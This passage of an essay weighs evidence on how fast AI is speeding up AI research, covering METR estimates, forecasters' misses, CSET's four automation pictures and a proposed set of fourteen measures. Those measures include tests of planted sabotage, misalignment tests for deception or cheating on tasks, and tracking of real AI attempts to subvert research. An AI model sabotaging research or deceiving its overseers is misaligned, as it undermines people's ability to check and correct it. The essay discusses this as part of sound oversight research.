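Ramez Naam's case against fast timelines also needs careful reading. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on this measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces, where tasks are messier. He cites internal OpenAI data from June to October 2026, when the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than such forecasts implied.

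This is good evidence against assuming that AI can already do long research projects alone, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI is speeding up research directed by people. Anthropic's staff told METR that their speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, and an assistant that handles hundreds of short tasks can save a lot of time without completing a long one. Naam also uses little if any Anthropic data, because he thinks the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

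How long a task AI can do depends heavily on the kind of task. In spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated that for software tasks that were easy to check and required few new ideas, AI could handle tasks about 20 times as long as METR's tests indicated. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the length was a half to a third of what METR's tests indicated. An optimist and a sceptic could each quote one of these estimates accurately and reach opposite conclusions about research.

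### Forecasters who expected less

Some forecasters looked at the right quantity and still underestimated it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd used Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would make the overall pace about 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project told him its estimate was similar. At that time, takeoff was still about two years away in its standard model with Kokotajlo's median settings.

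In April, Kokotajlo's group thought events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues called the amount of acceleration due to AI "very unexpected".

Todd's 1.2 should be compared with the 1.7 that METR's estimates imply for AI's effect, because METR's overall doubling also includes other causes. Even then, the two figures date from about half a year apart, and Anthropic's staff had stronger models by October. At the low end of METR's range, AI's effect would also be only about 1.2, the same as Todd's figure. So the forecasters were probably too cautious, but METR's result doesn't prove it.

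Outsiders also had worse information than Anthropic did. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider who read that report carefully and reasoned correctly could still have underestimated the acceleration.

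### Explosion or plateau

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. CSET reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier, with AI still worse than people at some important tasks.

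They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. CSET describes four.

| Picture | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the research, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and more |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the research, but the results don't improve AI enough to keep progress compounding |
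| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do hold back the rest |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

All four can look alike at first, because in each of them AI takes over some tasks and researchers get somewhat faster. People who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion can also each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first group could point to a lack of general intelligence. The second could blame the software that connected the models to the computer, and predict a sudden improvement once someone fixed it. When AI automates more tasks, the first group can reply that those were the easy ones to specify and check.

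METR's result hasn't settled the matter, because a speed-up of 1.7 fits two very different cases. Under Amdahl's law, the limit is a twofold speed-up if AI can help with only half of the work and a fivefold one if it can help with 80%. If AI can help with half, it already does that half almost six times as fast as people did, and little further gain is possible. If it can help with 80%, it does that share only about twice as fast, and most of the gain is still to come.

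The participants also disagreed about what would follow outside the laboratories. Some thought that AI able to automate AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or time for experiments that must be run one after another. In that case, AI companies could be highly automated well before the rest of the world noticed much change.

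Still, there was broad agreement that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. CSET warns that AI progress could accelerate hugely in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems went into use.

CSET recommends collecting better evidence, even though it may not settle the argument. CSET sorts research tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of research. The time AI takes to reach each level could suggest when it will reach the highest. As of its January 2026 report, CSET knew of no tests for the top two levels.

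### Fourteen measures

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures that would make such disagreements easier to resolve. They want to track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, and the "oversight gap" between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Measure | What it records | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Automation, pace |
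| Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Automation, pace, oversight |
| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to subvert the research | Oversight |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as deception or cheating on tasks | Oversight |
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year | Automation, pace |
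| Staff surveys | How people use AI and how much faster they think it makes them | Automation, pace, oversight |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as which training runs to start | Automation, oversight |
| Researchers' time | How people divide their hours between tasks, recorded by software | Automation, oversight |
| Defects | How much AI-produced work turns out to be faulty under different levels of checking | Oversight |
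| Real subversion | How often AI tries to undermine actual research, and how seriously | Oversight |
| Headcount | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Automation, pace, oversight |
| Use of chips | How computing power divides between research activities | Automation |
| Capital share | Spending on computing as a share of all research spending | Automation |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Automation, oversight |

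None of these methods is reliable alone. Companies could run the research tests cheaply, but the tests leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as vague goals and coordination between projects. Comparing teams would show whether people still add anything, but the result depends on how skilled those people are. A high detection rate in the planted-sabotage experiments shows that the checks work, but not whether the AI would attempt sabotage without instructions.

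The measures are more useful in combination. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the share of faulty work also rises, Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned. They also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, because AI might speed up one more than the other. Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could start by estimating headcount and chip use from public sources.

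For a dispute about recursive self-improvement, compute efficiency is the best single measure of pace, and permissions and high-stakes decisions are better measures of autonomy than the share of code. But none of the fourteen directly measures closure, the extent to which AI's work makes the next AI a better researcher. One of CSET's suggestions comes closer, which is to count the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. This would exclude dead ends, however many hours AI spent on them, but someone would have to judge who deserved the credit.

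### A question that an outcome could settle

"Will there be recursive self-improvement by 2028?" is a poor forecasting question, because two people could watch the same events and both claim to have been right. A better one names the quantity, the baseline, the period and the role of humans:

Between 1 November 2026 and 31 October 2027, will Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, gain at least 42 points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index while AI works without human supervision on no more than 10% of the company's AI research and development? A gain of 42 points is three times the yearly gain between March 2024 and October 2025.

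The baseline of about 14 points a year predates most of AI's help, so nobody has to multiply a trend that already includes the speed-up. Anthropic's models will gain about 27 points if the company keeps its current pace and about 54 if that pace doubles again. The threshold of 42 is roughly halfway between, so it separates a high pace from a rising one. The last condition uses the top level of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, at which AI works without human involvement. None of the company's research was at that level in August 2026.

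An outside evaluator would have to check the scores and use the same version of the index for both periods, because new benchmarks could change how much progress a point represents. The evaluator should also report the two halves of the answer separately, because "no" could mean either that progress stayed below the threshold or that it passed the threshold after AI had taken over much of the research. These outcomes call for very different responses.

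A "yes" would show that a large acceleration can continue while people direct the work. It would be evidence of compounding only if Anthropic had not added staff and chips much faster than before, so the company would also need to publish figures for both.
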